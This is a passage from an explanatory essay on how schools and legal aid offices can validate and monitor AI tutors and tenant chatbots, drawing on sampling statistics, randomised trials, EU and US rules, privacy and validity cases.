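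Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to name in advance who can suspend a system and to state how they will reconsider the decisions it affected. The person named shouldn't need permission from the vendor, or from a manager whose funding depends on how many people use the chatbot. Suspending the chatbot takes help away from tenants, so the office should have a phone line or printed guide ready. After the suspension, the office searches the log for other people who got the same wrong answer and contacts them.

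### What a clean sample allows

If a month's sample of 300 conversations contains no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, as with the clinic that ran its software silently on 300 cases. The exact upper limit, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%.

At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 9,900 serious errors. To bring the limit down to 100 in a million, lawyers would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a serious error. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours.

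The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot stayed the same. If the supplier replaced the model halfway through the month, the limit for the new model would be about 2%, because it would be based on only 150 conversations.

Random samples are especially poor at finding failures that affect small groups. Suppose 0.5% of the conversations are in Haitian Creole, and the chatbot gives the tenant the wrong deadline in all of them. In a million conversations, that would affect 5,000 tenants, yet the overall error rate could be as low as 0.5%. A random sample of 300 conversations would include an average of 1.5 in Haitian Creole, and there is a 22% chance that it would include none.

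The office can fix this by drawing a separate sample from each group it is worried about, then weighting the results by group size to estimate the overall rate. Even 20 conversations in Haitian Creole would expose the problem. But the office has to be able to identify the group. Software can easily detect a language, but the office can't identify tenants in subsidised housing if the chatbot never asked about it.

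### E-discovery and the rejected pile

Lawyers already use sampling to estimate what software has missed. During discovery in American lawsuits, each side usually has to hand over relevant documents that the other requests. When there are millions of emails and files, lawyers use e-discovery software to separate the documents that are probably relevant from the rest. To check the software, they read a random sample of the documents it rejected.

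Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. The software selects 100,000, and lawyers find that 80,000 of those are relevant. They then read 1,500 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. This suggests that the software missed about 9,000. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that it found:

recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

Allowing for sampling error, recall is probably between 84% and 94%. The two sides can then argue about whether that is good enough.

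A random sample from a month's log can estimate how many of the logged answers lawyers would call wrong. Williams argues that the statistical methods used in e-discovery don't apply to AI-written legal documents, because e-discovery has a fixed set of documents and a known total, whereas a generated brief is a single piece of writing, and a judgement about it doesn't generalise to others. That goes too far for monitoring, because a month's log is also a fixed set.

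Deciding what counts as a miss is harder. An e-discovery reviewer only has to judge whether a document is relevant to the request, while a reviewer of legal advice has to work out what a good lawyer would have told the tenant, and two good lawyers may disagree. E-discovery reviewers can also find missed documents among the rejected ones, but a reviewer of legal advice has to think of any defence the chatbot never mentioned. If the tenant complained to the housing inspector but never told the chatbot, the reviewer may have no way of finding out.

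The office could still use the method to check its own screening software. If the software flags 5% of conversations, lawyers can review a sample of the rest to estimate how many critical errors it missed.

### Small repeated trials in schools

Reading a tutor's transcripts won't show whether pupils are learning, so a school needs other evidence after an update. A large randomised trial may not finish before the tutor changes again. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) proposes running small randomised trials in ordinary classes and repeating them as the product changes. The first result is provisional, and later trials test whether it holds for other pupils, schools and versions. Researchers combine the results while still showing how they differ.

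Their example is Medly, an AI tutoring platform that sets pupils practice exam questions and marks their written answers against the exam boards' criteria. The trial was in English secondary schools, with pupils in Years 9 and 10 (aged about 13 to 15) who were revising one topic in biology, chemistry or physics for the GCSE, the national exam taken at about 16. An online platform assigned each pupil at random, so teachers couldn't choose who got the AI. One group was set a Medly activity of about 30 minutes each week for four weeks. The other group had the same amount of time to revise the topic with anything except Medly, and some classes used other digital platforms.

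At the end, after adjusting for starting scores, pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the others averaged 11.39. The difference is 0.33 SD, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.48. Both groups were allowed the same amount of time, so extra revision time is unlikely to explain the difference, although the researchers did not check how long pupils spent revising.

The study's biggest weakness is missing data. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, only 644 took the second, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). By a rough calculation, the benefit would have disappeared if the missing Medly pupils had taken the second test and averaged fewer than 5 marks, while the missing control pupils matched the rest of their group. That seems unlikely, but a less extreme difference could make the true effect noticeably smaller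 or larger.

The outcome test had only five questions and was not a standard exam. AI marked the answers and the pupils' own teachers checked them. Harrison and colleagues accept that this is no substitute for independent markers who don't know which group a pupil was in. The trial didn't test whether pupils remembered the material months later. Medly paid for the evaluation and provided access to schools that were already using its platform.

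Small trials are also poor at detecting changes between versions. If researchers repeated the trial at the same size with a new version of Medly, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the effect only if it moved by about 0.30 SD, which is nearly the whole benefit. Combining several trials gives a more precise average, but that average could hide one bad update. Randomly assigning pupils to the old or new version and comparing them directly is a better test of an update, though detecting a modest difference would still take many pupils.

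Two other changes would make repeated trials more convincing. First, researchers should report which model versions they tested. Harrison and colleagues call for explicit records of versions, but their own paper doesn't name the language models that Medly used. Second, researchers should register each trial before it starts and report every result, because a company that can run a trial every month could otherwise publish only the favorable ones.

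### The European duty and the American guidance

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

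The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), replaced that requirement with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027. Providers of exam graders will then have three months before the high-risk duties begin.

Providers must also report serious incidents as soon as they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died. If one company makes both an exam grader and the general-purpose model inside it, the reports go to the Commission's AI Office. Reports about a tool for judges go to national authorities.

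None of this applies to an algebra tutor that only gives feedback or to a tenants' chatbot, because neither is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. A school or legal aid office that wants monitoring for those uses has to arrange it by contract or do it itself.

The US has no equivalent general duty. A report by Rao and colleagues, published by NIST in March 2026 and based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether it stays available, how well it serves its users, whether it resists attack, whether it follows the rules, and what wider effects it has on people. How people use systems took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published research, which the researchers read as a possible sign that the subject is underexplored. It is also the category that matters most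 for tutoring, since a tutor can be accurate, secure and always available while students copy from it.

The report lists unsolved problems but doesn't tell organisations how to monitor. Participants complained about the lack of trusted standards, and some said it was unclear what to do after spotting an anomaly. A school can use the six categories to check its plan for gaps, but it won't find a sample size or a threshold for suspending its AI tutor.

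### Who can read the logs

Monitoring depends on someone reading conversations that users may have thought were private. A tenant might mention an illness or immigration status, and a pupil might describe trouble at home. Removing names helps, but Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity can still identify people. Staff could instead read automated summaries of many conversations, which protect privacy better but can leave out an error, such as a wrong deadline, that a lawyer would have noticed in the full text.

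Legal work adds the problem of privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure to the other side. A tenant who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help isn't talking to a lawyer, so a landlord might try to obtain the conversation. Williams notes that at least one New York court has conditionally protected a litigant's prompts as trial preparation material, but other courts may not do the same. A legal aid office whose lawyers supervise the chatbot probably has a stronger claim to confidentiality, but sharing logs with outside reviewers could weaken that claim. The office therefore has reason to review logs in-house and delete conversations after a set period, even though deletion makes old errors harder to trace.

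According to Demir, many law firms can't send client material to outside services. He suggests running the checking software on the firm's own computers. Demir trained a small model to imitate a larger commercial model that estimates whether any of several proposed holdings is correct. Training took about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor. The small model matched the larger one's overall accuracy but also repeated its mistakes, so a firm would have to test the small model on the firm's own work.

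With children, the school must also decide who can give permission. In the Medly trial, the researchers anonymised pupils' records and relied on headteachers' consent and the public-interest basis in UK data protection law. They defended this partly by citing evidence that asking every parent to opt in can bias a sample. Monitoring would have the same problem, because a school that reviewed conversations only from pupils whose parents had returned a form might miss the pupils who most needed help. But permission for a low-risk, four-week trial is a weak justification for storing every conversation a child has with a tutor for years. A school could keep full transcripts for a few weeks, let a small number of trained staff read a sample, and then keep only the error counts.

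Often no single organisation has enough information to judge whether the chatbot is working. The model's provider doesn't see pupils' exam marks, and the school, which does, may not know that the provider has changed the model. The company that sells the tutoring application may be unable to pass conversations to the provider because of its privacy promises to the school. Rao and colleagues also describe staff who use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor.

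A school or legal aid office can make monitoring and retesting easier through a contract that requires access to its own logs with version numbers, notice before each model change, and time to rerun its tests while the old version is still available. A tenant who uses a general-purpose chatbot at home has no such contract. The provider has a record of the conversation but doesn't know whether the tenant kept their home.

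## Assembling the evidence for one use

A school that wants an algebra tutor, or a legal aid office that wants a chatbot for tenants, can find plenty of nearly relevant evidence, such as benchmark scores, trials in other countries, and experiments with law students. Mukundan and colleagues propose that the institution write a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim people will rely on. They derive the duty to justify such claims from principles in the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on privacy.

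The main example is an employer that wants to reject job applicants automatically with a model that predicts who will stay for a year. Managers interpret a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The table applies the seven questions in a validity case to this employer.

| Question | The employer's problem |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | There are three claims: that the applicant will leave within a year, that they lack diligence, and that rejecting such people improves hiring |
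| Do the observations support that meaning? | The records must distinguish resignations from dismissals and from incomplete follow-up |
| What could undermine the inference? | People also leave because of working conditions or better offers |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | The records cover people hired under the old process, not everyone who applies |
| What reliance is justified? | Not automatic rejection, unless further evidence supports that policy |
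| Who must answer a challenge? | Someone with the power to set the score aside, for instance after an applicant explains a career break |
| When must reliance change? | When recruitment or working conditions change |

An assessor can then reach one of four findings. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it. The employer's managers, for example, would have to stop calling a low score poor diligence. If the meaning is clear but the evidence is too thin, the institution gathers more, narrows the use or waits. This finding would apply to automatic rejection. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use, with monitoring. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution suspends the use and reconsiders past decisions. A school that had adopted GPT Base because of its pupils' high practice scores would have had to do this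 once the exam results arrived.

Assessors shouldn't average the answers, because strong evidence on one question can't make up for a serious gap on another. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to set the required standard of evidence before testing, where feasible. The provider supplies evidence of what the product can do, and the deployer has to show that it works in the local setting. Any limit on use must appear in the interface and in staff procedures, since few people will see a restriction that appears only in the technical documentation.

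Nobody has yet tried the proposal. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs empirical evaluation, including tests of whether assessors reach consistent findings and whether it improves decisions. They add that a completed template does not provide assurance by itself.

### Where the method comes from

Educational testers have long used a similar method. The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* credits it to Michael Kane, who set it out in a 2006 book chapter, and traces the ideas to Lee Cronbach's work in the 1970s and earlier. On this view, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test's scores, not of the test itself.

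Suppose a school uses an algebra test to choose students for an advanced class. The school assumes that the markers scored the answers correctly and that students would have done about as well on similar questions. It also assumes that the scores reflect skill in algebra rather than reading speed, and that students with high scores will cope in the advanced class. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because students with high scores may not cope even if the marking was excellent.

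*The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies Kane's method to machine learning. Its last step is to narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. A broader claim needs stronger assumptions and more evidence, so it is much harder to show that a model is good at law than to show that a chatbot gives the right deadline for one county's eviction papers.

Safety engineers write a similar document called a safety case, or an assurance case if it also covers qualities such as security. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which a main claim rests on smaller claims, and those rest on evidence such as test results. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired.

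Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A school buys a finished AI product and, unlike the developer, can't see most of the decisions behind it, so it has to rely mainly on tests. This is a good reason for the school to keep its claim narrow.

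Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to rubber-stamp a system. A validity case could fail in the same way, especially if the vendor writes it. A validity case for a tutor has to show more than a safety case does, because a tutor could be safe and still teach nothing.

### Evidence that does not join up

Two sound studies may not support a conclusion drawn from combining them. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that finds its own sources. Together, these results don't establish that the reviewed drafts are nearly always right, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the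 citations in the drafts. If the application misses a controlling case in 20% of its searches, one reviewed draft in five could still be seriously wrong.

The same problem can arise when both studies use the same drafts. Suppose the highest-scoring systems mostly leave out authorities, while the lowest-scoring ones mostly invent them. Lawyers will then miss a larger share of the highest-scoring systems' errors, and an average catch rate will be too high for the systems a firm is most likely to buy.

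Reynolds recommends recording each study's system, cases, conditions, outcome and period. The Turkish trial tested GPT-4 with pupils in supervised sessions in 2023, with an exam straight afterwards. A school district that wants a homework tutor in 2027 would have a newer model, different students, no supervision and probably a later test. The trial therefore gives the district reason to worry about copying, but it can't show that the district's own tutor works.

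Testing the intended use directly is often better. Reynolds imagines an Ontario law firm that tests one frozen application on 200 questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. A lawyer reviews every memo. The firm requires 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a serious defect, and it allows no untraceable citations. On the enforceability questions, one of the 200 memos has a serious defect. The upper limit on the true rate is 2.35%, so the firm can use the application for these questions. When testers plant irrelevant cases among the search results, two memos have serious defects and the limit rises to 3.11%, so the test doesn't settle whether the application meets the 3% requirement when such cases are present. On the notice questions, 18 memos have serious defects and two contain untraceable citations,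 so the firm can't use the application for them.

If the firm had combined the two kinds of ordinary request, it would have found 19 defects in 400 memos, or 4.75%, and rejected a use that its evidence supports.

### Two validity cases side by side

The table outlines two hypothetical cases. One is for a large school district with at least 130 ninth-grade algebra classes. The other is for a legal aid office in a county where tenants facing eviction must file a written answer by a deadline or lose automatically. All thresholds are illustrative, and real eviction procedures vary.

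| | Algebra tutor | Tenants' adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Students offered the tutor for homework on linear equations do better on an unassisted test a month later than students who do the same homework without it | Tenants offered the adviser are less likely to lose by default than tenants with only the help already available |
| Users | Ninth-graders in the district's algebra classes | Tenants whom a landlord is suing in the county for unpaid rent |
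| Exclusions | Marking, choosing students' classes, other topics, untested languages | Other grounds for eviction, subsidised housing, hearings within two days, untested languages; the adviser refers these tenants to a lawyer |
| Required tests | At most 6 misjudgements in 600 pieces of students' working; no full solution before a genuine attempt in 300 conversations | No deadline that is too late in 300 simulated conversations; a possible defence missed in at most 8 of them |
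| Prospective study | Randomly chosen classes get the tutor for a term, and every class takes the same test | The office offers the adviser to randomly chosen tenants and follows everyone through court records |
| Permitted reliance, if the study succeeds | Homework practice; teachers may not use the conversations for marks | Preparing and filing an answer; the adviser may not tell anyone that they have no defence |
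| Revalidation triggers | A new model, instructions or curriculum; use in another grade | A new model, instructions, law or court form; a new group of tenants |

If the tutor made six misjudgements in 600, its true error rate would be below 2%, at 95% confidence. The working should come from the district's own students, because textbook mistakes are tidier than real ones. The rule about full solutions comes from England's standards for AI products in schools, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026). Under these standards, a product should also create some friction, or require a teacher's approval, before a student can switch to a mode that gives solutions more readily.

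The district still has to define "genuine attempt". A wrong first line should count and "no idea" shouldn't, but many messages fall between the two. Two teachers could separately label a hundred real messages. If they often disagree, the requirement is too vague to test.

About 130 classes should again be enough to detect a gain of 0.2 SD. A smaller district would need to join with its neighbours or accept a less certain result. Stronger pupils gained more in Sierra Leone, so the district should report results separately for students who start in the bottom quarter. It might require the 95% interval for those students to exclude a loss of 0.2 SD, roughly the harm GPT Base caused. Students in both groups could still open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. This makes the study more useful, because the district needs to know what happens when it offers a tutor to students who already have an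 easier way to finish their homework.

The tenants' adviser has to find out whether an exclusion applies, and some tenants won't know if their housing is subsidised. The tests should include people who answer "not sure", and the adviser should refer them to a lawyer too. The office could make calculating deadlines safer by using ordinary software. The language model would then only need to get the right date from the tenant, and the office could validate the calculation almost exactly as the maker of the insulin app would.

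Even if the adviser gives no late deadlines in 300 conversations, the true rate could be close to 1%, which would mean up to 20 dangerously late deadlines a year among 2,000 users. Eight missed defences in 300 conversations would put the true rate of missed defences below 5%.

The adviser is not allowed to tell tenants that they have no defence, because it would need all the facts relevant to every defence to rule them all out. It needs only a few supporting facts to suggest that a defence may apply. The ban will send some tenants with hopeless cases to a lawyer, taking up lawyers' time that other tenants need.

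The office can't show that the adviser helps tenants until some tenants have used it. Mukundan and colleagues therefore allow a controlled evaluation, with safeguards, before an assessor permits wider reliance. Until the results are available, the assessor would find the evidence insufficient in both cases, and students and tenants would use the tools only as part of the studies.

Model updates are harder to deal with. If the supplier replaces the tutor's model halfway through the term, the district can repeat its tests of working and conversations within days, but it can't repeat the trial. Passing the tests would show that the tutor still follows the rules, while the district would be assuming that students still learn as much when it does. That assumption seems reasonable for a minor update, but a major one would justify a new comparison between classes.

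### What carries over from regulated validation

| Step | Algebra tutor | Tenants' adviser | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | A student copies answers or practises a wrong method | A tenant misses a deadline or gives up a good defence | Yes |
| Requirements | No full solution before a genuine attempt | Ask when the papers arrived before giving a deadline | With adapting, because terms such as "genuine attempt" need agreed definitions |
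| Reference answers | An equation has one solution, but several replies may teach it well | Lawyers may disagree, and the law changes | With adapting |
| Proof of benefit | A later unassisted test | Court records and follow-up calls | With adapting for the tutor; legal help has no agreed endpoint |
| Outside approval | England plans to certify safety, but not learning | No body approves advisers for this use | No full equivalent |
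| Change control | Repeat the fixed tests before switching models | The same, and again when the law changes | Yes, if the supplier gives notice |
| Surveillance | Read sampled conversations and give regular unassisted tests | Read sampled conversations and call tenants after hearings | Yes |

*Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that England's Department for Education is consulting on a government-run scheme to certify products used in schools. Ministers may make it compulsory if too few companies take part. Like the department's current standards, the scheme will focus on safety.

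A government-backed pilot suggests that schools also need help assessing claims about learning. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the pilot found many companies making claims about their products' effects, most of them "impossible to substantiate". The Department for Education already tells suppliers in its standards to back their claims with robust evidence, and expects them to publish a plan for studying a product's effect on children's development, including hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. A supplier that did both properly would have written part of a validity case.

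England also has an organisation that could run the trials, the Education Endowment Foundation. Its *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a randomised trial of Aila, an AI lesson-planning tool, with 464 teachers in 108 schools. The foundation commissioned the National Foundation for Educational Research to run it. Teachers who used Aila spent about 49 minutes less a week on planning, though they used it less as the ten-week trial went on. The foundation also rates how much confidence each trial deserves, and it rated this one "high". The foundation could test AI tutors the same way, but it can't stop a school from buying one that fails.

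American courts approve some tools for their own staff. In New York, the court system's technology division approves them, but Williams explains that its approval means a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task.

An office that approved advisers for tenants would have to decide what counts as success. Diabetes researchers can measure average blood sugar, which most doctors accept as a useful sign that a treatment works. Housing lawyers have no measure so widely accepted. One tenant might file an answer on time, lose at the hearing and leave with a judgment on their record. Another might agree to move out in exchange for the landlord forgiving five months' rent. Both avoided default and both lost their homes, so neither measure would distinguish them, though the second tenant may have done much better. The office should report defaults, judgments, debts and whether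 tenants still have their homes, and decide before the study which matters most. Tenants should have a say in that choice.

### Four rival answers

Both cases rely on **validating each use**, and the biggest problem with this approach is the amount of work it takes. A legal aid office has few people who can design a trial, and thousands of schools and offices would need a case for every tool. Williams argues that New York's legal institutions already assign the evaluation of AI to those least able to do it, for example by telling legal aid programmes to establish their own error rates.

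Supporters can reply that institutions needn't do everything separately. Legal aid offices in one state could share test questions on state law, and each would add only its local forms and procedures. Districts with similar students and the same tutor could pool their trials. Sharing would make validation affordable for tools that institutions choose, but it wouldn't help a tenant who opens a general-purpose chatbot at home, because nobody would write the case for that use.

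**Testing general capabilities once** would cover that tenant. One laboratory could test each new model, publish the results within days and spare everyone else the expense. But the results may not predict what happens in use. The same model had different effects in the two Turkish chatbots, and people in the medical experiment did much worse with the models than the models did alone.

Better models may narrow that gap by asking for missing facts and explaining their advice more clearly, and a general test could measure both skills. Reynolds describes checking whether general scores predict local results by running several systems on the same local requests and seeing whether those with higher general scores make fewer errors. If they did in enough counties, a good general score could justify a much shorter local test. Until someone shows this, general tests are useful mainly for ruling out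 weak models.

Others would **rely on the responsible professional**. Lawyers and teachers know their clients and students, and a lawyer who files an invented case can face sanctions. This works best when the professional can check the output easily, as when a lawyer looks up a citation. But reviewers struggle to notice omissions, and a duty to review doesn't guarantee a careful review. Williams describes a Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

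The amount of reading is also a problem in schools. A teacher with 150 students who each have three conversations a week with an AI tutor would need 15 hours a week to read them all, at two minutes each. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports a related concern among tutors in England, who fear that the AI tutoring tools the government plans to offer disadvantaged pupils will lack human oversight.

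Defenders of professional responsibility can answer that lawyers and teachers don't have to read everything, because they can test a tool on a sample of their own work and concentrate on the errors it tends to make. That is sensible, but the professional then has to validate the use, and most tenants facing eviction have no lawyer to do that.

The strictest approach is to **permit only purpose-built products**, because each has a stated use that people can test and a company that must answer for it. The British government has taken a step in this direction by choosing six companies to develop AI tutoring tools for schools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). New York's courts have gone further with an interim policy for their own judges and staff, which treats general-purpose tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing.

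Building a product for one purpose doesn't make it good at that purpose, as the audit of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's research tool showed. Supporters of a ban on general-purpose chatbots would say that this is a reason to test purpose-built products, which is at least possible, and not a reason to allow products with no stated use. A more serious objection is that banning general-purpose chatbots for legal questions would take away what may be the only help some low-income people have, and replacements might not exist in every county or language. Williams cites a national survey in which low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

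Suppose that 330 of every 1,000 tenants would lose by default without a chatbot. If the chatbot kept 60 of them from defaulting but its bad advice caused 10 others to default, the total would fall to 280. Withholding it would protect those 10, but the 60 would default. An office might still withhold it, because the 10 could blame the office for their loss, while the 60 would never know that the chatbot could have helped them.

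But a chatbot could also do more harm than good, so the claim that it is better than nothing needs evidence too. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a safety case can include an argument that the system is no worse than a baseline. For a tenant without a lawyer, that baseline includes internet searches, printed guides, friends and the tenant's own judgement. In the medical experiment, people with similar everyday resources did at least as well as those using language models.

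Delay also does harm, because tenants will lose their homes while the office plans its study. The office could reduce that harm by releasing the safest parts first, such as the deadline calculator, help with the court's form and referrals to a lawyer. It could then offer advice on defences to a randomly chosen half of the tenants, which would help some people sooner if the advice is good and limit the damage if it is not.
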